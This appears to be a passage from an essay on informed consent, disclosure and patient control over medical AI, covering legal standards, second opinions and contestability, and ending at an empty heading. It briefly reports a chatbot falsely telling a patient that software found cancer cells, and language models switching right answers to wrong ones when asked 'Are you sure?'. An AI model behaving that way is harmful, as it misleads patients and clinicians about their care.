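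Recall questions can show that patients signed a consent form without understanding what they agreed to. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of US cancer patients enrolled in clinical trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had been proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. In addition, 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

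In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. It's harder to pass than a multiple-choice question, and it also tests the clinician, because a wrong answer may mean the explanation was poor.

To find out whether the woman can use the information, the radiologist could change a fact and ask whether her choice would change. We can write down what a consistent answer would look like. Let p be the chance that the nodule is malignant, d how bad she thinks a three-month delay would be if it is, and b how bad she thinks an unnecessary biopsy would be if it isn't. A biopsy suits her better if

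p × d > (1 − p) × b, which is the same as p > b / (b + d)

If she thinks the delay would be three times as bad as the unnecessary biopsy, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If she had only the alarm to go on, she would choose the biopsy if told that 32% of the hospital's alarms are cancers, and the repeat scan if told that the figure for women is 21%. Patients don't do this algebra, and she also has the radiologist's reading of her scan. But if she is using the figure, she should be able to say roughly how low it would have to be before she preferred to wait.

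She could also know the figure and not believe it applies to her, perhaps because nobody in her family has had cancer. LIMSWiki's *Informed consent* lists appreciation, which includes believing that the facts will affect oneself, as a separate part of decision-making capacity. A recall test would miss this, but a conversation about her reasons might reveal it.

### How much understanding consent requires

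The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that people typically consider consent sufficiently informed when a competent patient receives full disclosure, fully understands it and agrees voluntarily. Hardly anyone would meet this standard if it were taken literally. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp require substantial rather than full understanding. They treat consent as a patient's autonomous authorisation of a plan, which must also be intentional and substantially free of other people's control. The patient has to understand the facts that matter to her decision, including that she is authorising something, but she can miss minor details.

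Courts have mostly asked what the doctor had to disclose rather than what the patient understood. The leading American case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), concerned a young man who had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material, and must be disclosed, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that roughly half of US jurisdictions use a patient-based standard like this one. The rest require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician customarily would.

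The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would likely attach significance to it. A slight risk of a collapsed lung could therefore matter more to a patient whose sister's lung had collapsed after a biopsy. The court added that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

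Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to go further and require physicians to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in a passage that the University at Buffalo quotes, describes a dilemma for such proposals. Patients regularly fail to understand basic facts, so if consent requires understanding, malpractice is widespread. But if no feasible reform would make patients understand, insisting that they do would deny people valuable treatment.

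Experts seem to have this difficulty too. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before they donate samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. About a third of potential donors did not understand them all, even after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, over 30% of the panel were then unwilling to exclude people who still did not understand them.

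Millum and Bromwich avoid the dilemma by denying that a patient must understand everything a doctor must disclose. They imagine a trial of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only about A and B, discloses both and warns that there may be others. The volunteer's consent seems valid. In the other version, she also knows about C but gives the same explanation. The volunteer understands exactly as much as before, but his consent now seems invalid because she has controlled his decision by withholding C.

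On their account, disclosure is meant to prevent this kind of control. Clinicians must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judge that the patient would reasonably expect to hear it. Valid consent requires the patient to understand much less than this. She must understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks the question is about traffic on the highway, her "yes" is not consent.

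This separates withholding a fact from failing to collect it, which a single standard would confuse. A hospital that knows the 21% figure for women but quotes 32% to a woman is withholding a relevant fact, but if it never compared women with men, it has withheld nothing and her consent could be valid. That seems to reward hospitals for not checking. Millum and Bromwich answer that professionals have a separate duty to keep up their expertise, but their example is a researcher who hasn't read recent journals. A radiologist can't look up figures that nobody has collected, so for software the duty must also fall on the hospital and the developer.

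They also set a very low minimum for understanding. In one of their examples, a man with epilepsy, Billy, agrees to join a trial that will implant a device in his brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the risks, barely skims the form and asks no questions. They accept that his consent may be valid but think it could still be wrong to enrol him, because clinicians also have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows with the stakes. Faden and Beauchamp would more likely say that Billy has not given informed consent at all. On either view, the doctor should stop and make sure Billy knows the risks.

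### Knowing the model and knowing the choice

A patient might be able to recite every weight in the nodule formula but believe that the biopsy is compulsory once the software has raised an alarm. Her consent would not be valid, because she doesn't know that she can refuse.

Another patient knows nothing about how the model works. She can state her two options and the main risks of each, and she knows that about four in five alarms for women are false. She understands enough to choose, and learning the model's weights would add little.

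Suppose a patient pastes her report into a chatbot, which tells her in clear, friendly sentences that the software has found cancer cells in her nodule. This is false, because a scan doesn't show individual cells, but she reasonably concludes that waiting would be foolish. She can name the risks of a biopsy, explain the plan in her own words and say when she would change her mind, and she rates her understanding 5 out of 5. Her mistake comes to light only if someone asks what she thinks the software found. The radiologist should ask this whenever software played a part, because the patient may have heard about it elsewhere.

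### Does an opaque model prevent an informed decision?

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque models conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which practitioner and patient share information and deliberate together. Their argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: If an AI system is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than a practitioner, she should align her medical verdict with its output.

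Premise 2: Patient-centred medicine requires her to explain to the patient why she recommends what she does.

Premise 3: If the system is opaque, nobody can explain why it produced its output.

Conclusion: A practitioner who follows a superior but opaque system cannot meet the requirements of patient-centred medicine.

In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a network gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why, her doctor can only say that the network is very reliable. In a second version, the network also ranks treatments by likelihood of success, and it puts the removal of both breasts well above the hormonal treatment that Mary strongly prefers. Her doctor can explain the options and their side effects, but not why the hormonal treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks something she needs for an informed decision.

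They anticipate the comparison with drugs that work for unknown reasons, and reply that a doctor can usually at least describe the people in the trials. A network might rely on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would make no sense to anyone. But a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the software's data too, as Blackman and Veerapen answered in the case of lithium.

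A familiar reply is that consent requires knowledge of risks, benefits and alternatives, not of mechanisms. If the network's figures are well tested, Mary knows how likely each treatment is to work and what it might do to her, so she can decide whether a better chance is worth losing both breasts. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. Giacobello (2025) disagrees in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, arguing that autonomy risks becoming empty if patients have to make serious decisions without knowing the logic behind the machine's output.

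The reply works unless the reason for a figure would show that the figure is wrong for this patient. Suppose the network ranks hormonal treatment low for Mary mainly because she lives far from the hospital, and past patients who lived far away often missed their check-ups. Mary's brother could drive her to every appointment, so her chances may be better than the network estimates. She has heard the risks, benefits and alternatives, but one of the numbers is misleading, and only the mechanism would explain why. Hospitals therefore have good reason to investigate what drives such rankings. If they can't find out, Mary's doctor can tell her so, and she can decide with that uncertainty in mind, as patients often do.

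The first premise also seems too narrow to support the argument, because accepting the network's estimate doesn't settle what to recommend. Bjerring and Busch say that a patient's values can override the obligation to follow the system. They also describe their cases as extreme and expect many medical systems to be less opaque. Their argument establishes that a doctor who can't answer Mary's question offers her less than shared deliberation at its best, but not that Mary's consent would be invalid.

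### Does the patient have to know that software was used?

Many writers think patients should be told when AI is used in their care. Justia's *Is informed consent necessary when artificial intelligence is used for patient care* (2024) holds that patients should know how and why clinicians reach their recommendations, including whether they worked with an AI model. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) argue that disclosure recognises people's dignity, and so has value even if it changes nothing. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, fear that without disclosure a new paternalism could develop from the unsupported belief that "computers know best". In DataEthics.eu's *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment*, Rune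 Kligenberg of the Danish National Center for Ethics says that disclosure also protects patients from harm and increases trust.

Cohen doubts that existing American law requires doctors to tell patients that AI was involved in their care. Most courts focus on the diagnosis, the treatment, the alternatives and their risks and benefits, so he looks for analogies in less typical cases. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a surgeon should have told a patient how little experience he had with her operation. If a surgeon's inexperience is material, perhaps a program's involvement is too. But a substantial majority of courts have rejected claims like the one in *Johnson*, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material. Cohen thinks a duty is more plausible if the patient asks about AI, if the system is especially opaque, if it has an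 outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care.

To win a lawsuit, a patient must also show that an undisclosed risk occurred and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have chosen differently if she had known about it. If the woman's lung collapsed during the biopsy, she would struggle to win by arguing that nobody had mentioned the software, because the radiologist recommended the biopsy before seeing the score.

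Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no ethical duty to tell patients they use these systems, though he doesn't claim that disclosure is a bad idea. Supporters of disclosure point to the risks of the software, such as attacks with manipulated images, poor performance in new hospitals and bias against some groups. Hatherley replies that the main danger of manipulated images is insurance fraud, and that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has shut down operating theatres. He argues that hospitals should restrict or stop using systems that perform unreliably. Warning patients instead would shift responsibility to them and could help the hospital avoid blame.

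Hatherley also rejects an argument from patients' rights. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, based on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse any healthcare practice about which they have rational concerns, including managed care. He also thinks it is inconsistent to demand that doctors disclose a program's bias but not their own implicit biases.

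Hatherley is right that consent can't make bad software acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, also want to separate respect for autonomy from the duties to benefit patients and treat them justly. But good software has risks too. A hospital tries to prevent collapsed lungs during biopsies and still tells patients about the risk. The woman's software might be worth keeping even though most of its alarms for women are false, but she would still need to know what share are false to decide how much weight to give her own alarm.

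The answer to the charge of inconsistency is that if the hospital had measured the radiologist's accuracy and found it much worse for women, the woman should hear about that too. *Race in the Machine* argues that the consent process should inform people of colour that medical AI likely encodes centuries of unequal care. That warning may often be justified, but it leaves a patient unsure what to do about her result. Accuracy figures for the program, broken down by patient group, would help her more, if the hospital has them.

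### Note-taking, a second reader and a system that decides alone

The materiality test gives different results for different uses of software. Suppose a program listens to the consultation and drafts the radiologist's notes. This probably wouldn't matter to a reasonable patient choosing between a biopsy and a repeat scan. She may well object to being recorded, so the hospital should ask her permission, but to protect her privacy rather than to inform her choice of treatment. It would be different if the notes fed the nodule software, because the formula would not flag an error such as a false statement that she had never smoked. The easiest protection is to have her check the notes.

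The use of a program that reads the scan alongside the radiologist is material if it changed the recommendation. If its output only matched the radiologist's view, a reasonable patient might not care, although mentioning it takes only a sentence. Disclosure matters more when the two disagree. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of whether a doctor who overrules the software has to tell the patient. If the software flagged nothing and the radiologist still wanted a biopsy, most patients would want to know before agreeing to it. They might also want to know if the radiologist decided against proposing a biopsy because the software flagged nothing. However, Cohen notes that some US states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so a patient there who is sent home without treatment may have no claim.

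Patients are most clearly owed disclosure when a system decides alone. A patient who receives a prescription or an all-clear normally assumes that a clinician has considered her case. If no clinician has, saying nothing leaves her with a false belief about something she would reasonably expect to be told. Millum and Bromwich count this as deception by omission. Cohen suggests comparing it to ghost surgery, where someone other than the expected surgeon operates. Hatherley's argument doesn't cover these systems, because he limits it to software that assists a clinician.

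### Literacy, numeracy and time

Consent forms for research are typically very long and exceed the recommended eighth-grade reading level, according to studies Millum and Bromwich cite. Menon and colleagues report that the American Medical Association expects doctors to use middle-school language with little jargon. Millum and Bromwich argue that a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what he learns as much as if she had said nothing, and that the same is true of technical jargon. A hospital that keeps using a leaflet it knows patients can't follow, when it has a clearer one, may be undermining their consent.

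Even people who read well can misunderstand numbers. A patient comparing "1 in 5" with "1 in 12" may think the second risk is higher because 12 is the bigger number. The radiologist can avoid this by using the same denominator and telling the woman "21 in 100" and "8 in 100". If she still finds the figures hard to use, "most of these alarms are false, but quite a few are not" may be enough for her to decide.

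Adding four minutes of teach-back to each of 15 daily consultations would take up an hour of a clinic's day. Since the duty to help people decide well grows with the stakes, the clinic should give that time to patients facing a biopsy before those choosing an acne cream. It also shouldn't treat teach-back as an exam. If a hospital refused a biopsy to a woman who failed because she struggles with percentages, a rule meant to protect her would keep her from the care she wanted. A wrong answer should lead to another explanation, perhaps with a picture or an interpreter.

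### When a patient doesn't want to know

Some patients don't want to hear the odds. The court in *Montgomery* accepted this choice, comparing it to ignoring the leaflet that comes with a medicine. If the woman says, "Please don't give me percentages, just tell me what you advise", the radiologist can respect that. She still has to know that she is agreeing to a needle in her lung and that she can refuse, because otherwise it's unclear what she has agreed to.

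She also needs to know roughly what she is turning down. A patient who declines "the technical details" may think this means only a lecture about neural networks, and not realise that she has also declined to hear how often the alarm is wrong for women. The radiologist could ask about the two separately. The choice also has to be hers. A doctor may keep quiet about the alarm to spare her worry, but Millum and Bromwich hold that withholding a fact out of kindness can still invalidate consent if it would have changed her decision.

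### Relying on the clinician

Patients constantly rely on other people's knowledge, and it would be odd to forbid this only when software is involved. Millum and Bromwich discuss a proposal by the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan about clinical trials. He argues that if independent reviewers have checked a trial and its expected benefits to participants outweigh the risks, participants' interests are already protected, so they need to understand only what it means to consent and, in basic terms, what will happen to them.

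The idea applies to some medical care. A patient with a broken wrist can reasonably let a doctor choose the type of cast. The idea fits the woman's case less well, because nobody can say in advance that the biopsy is in her interest. Whether it is worth the risk depends partly on how she feels about needles and waiting. The radiologist can know the medical facts on her behalf, but needs her to say how she feels.

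The patient's reliance on her radiologist is also only as well founded as the radiologist's own reasons for advising a biopsy. She has good reason to trust a radiologist who read the scan before opening the score and who knows how the software performs in women. If the radiologist simply followed the alarm, the patient is trusting a program that the radiologist may know little more about than she does. She can't examine the program, but she can ask whether the radiologist would have advised a biopsy without it, and what evidence there is that it works for women.

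## What control a patient can have

A patient has control over a decision to the extent that what she knows, wants or objects to can change her care. Asking how well the software works for women therefore helps her only if the answer can change her care. If the hospital responds to every alarm with a biopsy and offers no alternative, learning that only 21% of the alarms for women are right does not help her.

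Ethicists have written much less about patient control than about explanations. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) sorted 187 papers by their main theme. About a third dealt mainly with transparency and explainability, and 8.6% with patient autonomy.

Control consists of several powers, and a patient can have one without the others. Holm (2024) would give patients at least a right to know whether and how their care involved AI and what data the AI used. He would add rights to contest the result, get a second opinion and refuse AI. Control also includes getting wrong data corrected and having one's own values weighed.

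| Power | What the woman needs to know | Does she need an explanation of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the software | That it read her scan, and whether it affected the advice | No |
| Declining it | What her care would be like without it | No |
| Correcting its data | What data it used and where they came from | It helps if there are many entries |
| Having her values weighed | What each option would do to her, and what goal any ranking serves | Only of the goal |
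| Getting a second opinion | Whether the second opinion is independent of the first | No |
| Contesting the outcome | The reasons for the decision, and who can change it | Partly |

### Knowing about the software and declining it

A patient can't decline or question software she has never heard of, so several of her other powers depend on being told about it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical test, under which the software's influence is material if its output served as a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising an option, or for deciding how urgent the care is. An alarm that led to a biopsy instead of a repeat scan would count, but a spelling aid would not. The test comes from a synthesis of 21 sources, and nobody has yet tried it in clinics. A Council of Europe report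 recommends that software dealing directly with patients identify itself as artificial.

A stronger form of control is the power to decline AI, which Ploug and Holm (2023) describe in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* as a right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis or treatment plan, even if those physicians use equipment that contains AI. They still base this right mainly on patients' rational concerns about AI's role in society.

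*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this basis for it, because a hospital would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. It bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. That seems better, since a competent patient can also refuse a biopsy without proving that her reasons are rational.

One objection to letting patients refuse the software is that those who do may get worse care. The woman with the nodule could easily refuse, because her radiologist reads the scan first and could leave the score unopened. She would lose a check that catches 45 of every 50 cancers at her hospital, and the radiologist alone might miss some of those. If she knows this, the risk is hers to take. But she has to hear about the software before the radiologist opens the score, because the radiologist can't forget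 it afterward.

Refusal can also burden other people. No clinician normally reads the photographs in automated eye screening, so a patient who refuses the software needs a specialist's time. Where specialists are scarce, someone with damaged eyes may wait longer. The 2020 paper would limit the right to refuse if the costs are too high, if other patients would lose adequate care, or if a physician would have to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment. These limits are reasonable, but a hospital could stretch "too high" to cover any inconvenience. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. A hospital that replaces all its human readers with software has removed that alternative, even if its consent form still lets patients refuse.

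If hospitals asked for consent to every program, patients would get tired of being asked. Ploug and Holm cite studies suggesting that people come to consent out of habit, partly because they can't get the benefit any other way. A woman given six forms will probably sign them all, including the one for software that detects nodules. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) favours matching disclosure to risk, so that clinicians tell patients about higher-risk systems without spending time on low-impact ones. A hospital could list its minor programs in a general notice and ask for a decision only where saying no would change something.

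### Correcting the data

Software may work from health records that are old, incomplete or wrong. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) argues that a patient needs to know what types of personal data the software used, and where that data came from, to protect herself.

A patient can check the nodule formula's three inputs, but not the hundreds of entries that a program might take from her whole record. A list of the entries that contributed most to her score would show her which to check first. This explanation gives her some control even if it isn't perfectly faithful to the model, because she can compare each entry with what she knows about herself. But if the list leaves out an incorrect entry that affected her score, she may never find the mistake.

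The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more generally for explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Institutions make decisions about people who often can't avoid dealing with them. Vredenburgh argues that these people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within the institution. They need to understand the rules in advance so they can plan, and the reasons afterwards so they can spot mistakes and hold someone responsible. If nobody explains the rules, people must rely on the institution to notice its own errors.

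Her argument fits background scores well. Suppose a program picks smokers from health records and invites them for a lung scan. A woman whose record wrongly says she never smoked will not be invited, and she can't contest the decision because nobody has told her about it. If she learns that the program uses smoking history, she can ask her doctor to correct the record. To do this, she needs to know the rule, but not how the developers chose its weights.

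The argument is weaker for a decision that a patient discusses with her doctor, who can find the error or speak up for her. An explanation also achieves little unless somebody acts on what the patient finds. If a clerk corrects her smoking history but nobody runs the software again, her care will stay the same.

### Whose values decide the ranking

Some programs rank treatments as well as predicting their results. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology to argue that such rankings could return medicine to paternalism. Ranking treatments requires a standard for what makes one better than another, such as how long patients live. If that standard is fixed and hidden in the software, patients receive recommendations based on values they may not share.

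Suppose the woman's biopsy found cancer and a program ranked two treatments for it. With treatment A, patients live four years on average but often feel ill. With treatment B, they live three years and feel much better. The program scores survival as a share of five years, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. It scores quality of life from 0 to 1 and gives A 0.5 and B 0.8. It then combines the two, with w as the weight on survival:

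score = w × survival + (1 − w) × quality of life

For A this comes to 0.5 + 0.3w, and for B to 0.8 − 0.2w.

| Weight on survival | Score for A | Score for B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.64 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.72 | B |

The medical predictions are the same in every row. If a developer sets the weight at 0.8, the system recommends A to everyone with these predictions, including patients who would give up a year to feel well.

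Asking the woman how much weight to give survival would not fully solve the problem. If she chose 0.7, A would win by 0.71 to 0.66. But if the program measured survival as a share of ten years instead of five, A would score 0.4 for survival and B 0.3, and B would win by 0.45 to 0.43. She can't choose a meaningful weight without knowing the scale, and few patients would think to ask about it. Di Palma and colleagues similarly warn that a model may use a time horizon that is irrelevant to the patient.

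The usual explanations of a model would not reveal this choice. SHAP divides a score among the patient's inputs, such as her age or the size of her tumour. The weight on survival isn't an input, because it is the same for every patient, so even a faithful SHAP explanation would not include it. She needs to know what goal the ranking serves and to see the separate predictions of four years and three years, so that she can weigh them herself.

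Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, replied to McDougall that advice differs from a decision. A doctor and a patient can indeed ignore a ranking if they see both treatments and their likely results. But if the patient sees only the top recommendation, the developer has already chosen between the treatments by setting the weight.

McDougall wants software that can respond to each patient's values and help doctors discuss them. Di Palma and colleagues describe a review of 67 studies, which found many programs that predicted patients' preferences but few that helped patients think about their own priorities. A prediction might help when a patient is unconscious. If the patient can speak, asking is simpler, and the patient can correct the answer.

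### A second opinion

Ploug and Holm set out their case for a second opinion in premises, which come to this:

Premise 1: People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.

Premise 2: AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.

Premise 3: Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a second opinion does.

Premise 4: A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.

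Premise 5: There are no compelling reasons against such a right.

Conclusion: Patients should have a right to a second opinion when AI takes part in their care.

A patient who refuses the software avoids its mistakes but does nothing to correct them, and she also loses its benefits. As the software improves, she loses more by refusing, so she is more likely to give in. With a second opinion, she can keep the benefits and still have a chance of catching a mistake.

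Ploug and Holm limit the right to an outside opinion to cases involving AI, although doctors make mistakes too. They argue that a doctor can reconsider and may not repeat a mistake, whereas a fixed model always gives the same output for the same data. The treating doctor may also have already deferred to the software. These are good reasons to want an outside opinion when AI is involved, but they don't show that other patients need one less. Ploug and Holm accept that a general right may become more important if doctors lose skills by relying on AI.

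Language models sometimes change their answers, but they don't reliably judge whether those answers are right. Di Palma and colleagues report a test in which researchers asked ten models "Are you sure?" without giving them new clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

Ploug and Holm would also let another AI system give the second opinion if it is substantially independent of the first, though they don't specify what independence requires. The earlier example shows why independence matters. Of the 76 women's nodules that raised an alarm, 16 were malignant. If a second program had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% for these women, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 14 of the cancers and 6 of the 60 harmless nodules. About 70% of these double alarms would be right, compared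 with 21% of the first program's alarms. Of the 56 nodules the second program cleared, only about 2 would be cancers. Either result could easily change a woman's choice.

If the second program is the same model under another brand name, it will flag all 76 nodules again. The chance of cancer will still be 21%, but she will probably feel surer of it. Most pairs of programs would fall between these extremes, because developers often use similar training scans and some nodules are hard for any program to classify. Before she relies on a second program, she should ask who made it and which scans they trained it on. A second radiologist isn't automatically independent either, and should read the scan without seeing the score or the first report.

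A second opinion doesn't require an explanation of either model, but someone has to pay for it. Ploug and Holm think the health system should be mainly responsible for providing second opinions, while insurers or public funders would need criteria for when to cover them. The fifth premise is therefore hard to accept without limits. A second reading is easier to justify before a biopsy than before a prescription for acne cream. An emergency may also leave no time for a second physician, although another program might still be quick enough.

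### Contesting the outcome

Ploug and Holm think explainability should mean that patients can contest a decision, which is to challenge it and have someone reconsider it. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but a patient gains nothing from that right unless she has enough information to make a case. In their 2020 paper, Ploug and Holm list 13 items of information under four dimensions.

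| Dimension | What the hospital must be able to tell her | What the woman might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What personal data the software used, and from which sources | Did it use the wrong smoking history? |
| Bias | What data the developers trained it on, who labelled them, and how anyone tested for bias | Why are its alarms less often right for women? |
| Performance | How accurate it is and how anyone measured that, the main factors behind the result, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision | What finding would make a repeat scan the better choice? |
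| Division of labour | What the software did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible | Did the radiologist read the scan first? |

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their clinician's explanation, so clinicians don't have to go through all 13 items with every patient. The only thing they must always disclose is that AI gave advice. The hospital must have the remaining information ready in case someone contests the result, and it must train its staff to explain that information. It can do this only if the developer provides the information.

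Ploug and Holm say that their requirements don't make the software less accurate, because nobody has to follow the model's calculations step by step. That is true of 12 of the items. The remaining item, the main factors behind the result, is a problem for an opaque image model, because the hospital would have to use something like a heat map, and heat maps often miss the finding. The hospital should instead admit that it doesn't know which features mattered. The woman could still make a case from the other items.

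On the bias dimension, if a patient can show that bias is plausible, Ploug and Holm would also give her a right to have her own case investigated, for instance by running the software again on altered data. If the program reads health records, staff could change "female" to "male" and see whether the score moves, but a scan has no such entry to change. The figures of 21% for women and 45% for men do not prove bias by themselves, because cancer may be rarer among the women's nodules, but they are a good enough reason to investigate.

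The list leaves out the goal the software serves. Ploug and Holm wrote it for diagnosis, where the goal may matter less, but a patient choosing between treatments A and B needs to be able to object to the weight the software gives to survival. Di Palma and colleagues include this in contestability. They note that a system prompted from an insurer's point of view may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even when the clinical facts are the same.

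In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a set of patient rights in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. According to the press release *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025), patients could ask for an explanation or a second opinion, give or withdraw consent to the use of AI, and refuse any diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent. This last right would cover, for example, a program that searched people's public posts for signs of depression. The commentary argues that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates medical AI by its level of risk, overlooks differences in what patients want. One patient may care most about accuracy and another about how large a part AI plays in her care, so a single safety standard cannot suit both.

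These are proposals, and the law grants only some of them. Even a legal right to contest would be of little use if the person hearing the complaint couldn't change the plan.

### The clinician's control and the patient's

Demands for human control over medical AI usually mean control by a clinician. Yu argues that clinicians must not only be present but also have the information and opportunity to review the software's decision, intervene and reverse it. These powers would make the software safer, but they belong to the clinician. A radiologist might carefully check every alarm, overrule the bad ones, and then present each patient with a single plan. Her patients would have no more say than before the hospital bought the software.

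The patient would be worse off if the radiologist simply followed the AI's alarm. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the physician follows a recommendation that nobody can explain and the patient then follows the physician. A signature on the biopsy order would show that a human was involved, but neither the radiologist nor the patient would really have made the decision.

A patient can also have some control when no clinician checks the software. In the planned second phase of Utah's pilot, a prescription could go to the pharmacy before any physician has looked at it. The patient could still ask for a human, see her own doctor or leave the medicine at the counter. She is the one who can say whether a treatment is worth its burdens, but she probably couldn't tell that the drug had become dangerous for her kidneys. A physician might notice, since clinicians are better placed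 to catch medical errors.

Some patients may prefer to have no clinician involved. Ploug and Holm argue that people should have a right to choose a fully automated decision if it is likely to produce a better result than one with human participation. By contrast, the charter proposed in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2025) includes a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. The two proposals are compatible if patients can waive the charter's protection, but a complete ban on automated decisions would take that choice away from them.

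Not every patient can use these powers. An unconscious patient can't refuse software or ask for another opinion, and in an emergency, asking a patient first may delay her treatment. Yu adds that relatives, clinicians and the hospital may disagree about whether to use AI, so someone has to settle in advance who decides.

### All the explanation or all the options

Suppose the hospital used the nodule formula and explained it completely, so the woman knows every weight, what each input contributed and which changes would have prevented the alarm. But the hospital's policy is to follow every alarm with a biopsy, and it doesn't offer a repeat scan. If she refuses the biopsy, she gets no follow-up. She can still use the explanation in one way, which is to have the nodule measured again. If it turns out to be less than 11 mm across, there is no alarm and no biopsy. If the 12 mm measurement is correct,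 understanding her score doesn't give her any other options.

Now suppose the score came from an image model and nobody can explain it. The radiologist offers her a biopsy or a repeat scan, describes the risks of each, and tells her that about one in five alarms for women is correct. A second radiologist then reads the scan without seeing the score or the first report. The woman can choose the repeat scan if she dreads the needle, or the biopsy if she can't bear to wait, and the hospital will do what she chooses. She knows far less about the software than she did with the formula, but she has much more control over her care.

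A patient has less control if software also chose her options. Suppose a scheduling program removed the option of a repeat scan after six weeks because past patients from her area often missed early appointments. She could choose freely between the two remaining options, but she would not know there had been a third. A second radiologist might mention the six-week scan. Otherwise, she could object only if someone told her the program's rule. She might then point out that she has never missed an appointment.

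## Do explanations help clinicians catch the software's errors?

A patient who can't examine the software has to rely on her radiologist to notice when it is wrong. At the woman's hospital, it is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 nodules, counting both false alarms and missed cancers. Few of these errors will affect a patient if the radiologists catch most of them. But if they accept every output, their review doesn't protect patients, even if they can explain the decision well afterwards.

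An explanation could reveal an error, for example if a heat map highlights a blood vessel or written reasoning gets the patient's age wrong. But it could also make a wrong output more convincing, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### How to test a clinician's check

Comparing clinicians' average accuracy with and without explanations can hide what happens when the software is wrong. Suppose the hospital's radiologists classify 85% of nodules correctly without the software. That figure and the others in this table are invented, except for the software's 900 correct and 100 incorrect classifications.

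| What radiologists see | Correct when the software is right (900 nodules) | Correct when the software is wrong (100 nodules) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Scan and score | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Scan, score and explanation | 97% | 30% | 90.3% |

If s is the share of outputs that are right, the last column is

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy when the software is right) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

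For the bottom row, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.903. The explanation raises accuracy slightly, but radiologists catch 30 of the software's 100 errors instead of 45. The hospital might accept this because three more patients in every 1,000 get a correct reading, but it can't claim that explanations help its radiologists catch errors.

A good experiment therefore reports clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. These figures show whether clinicians follow the software when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Few experiments report all four figures. Experiments that test wrong advice usually make it far more common than it would be in a hospital, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases.

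### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

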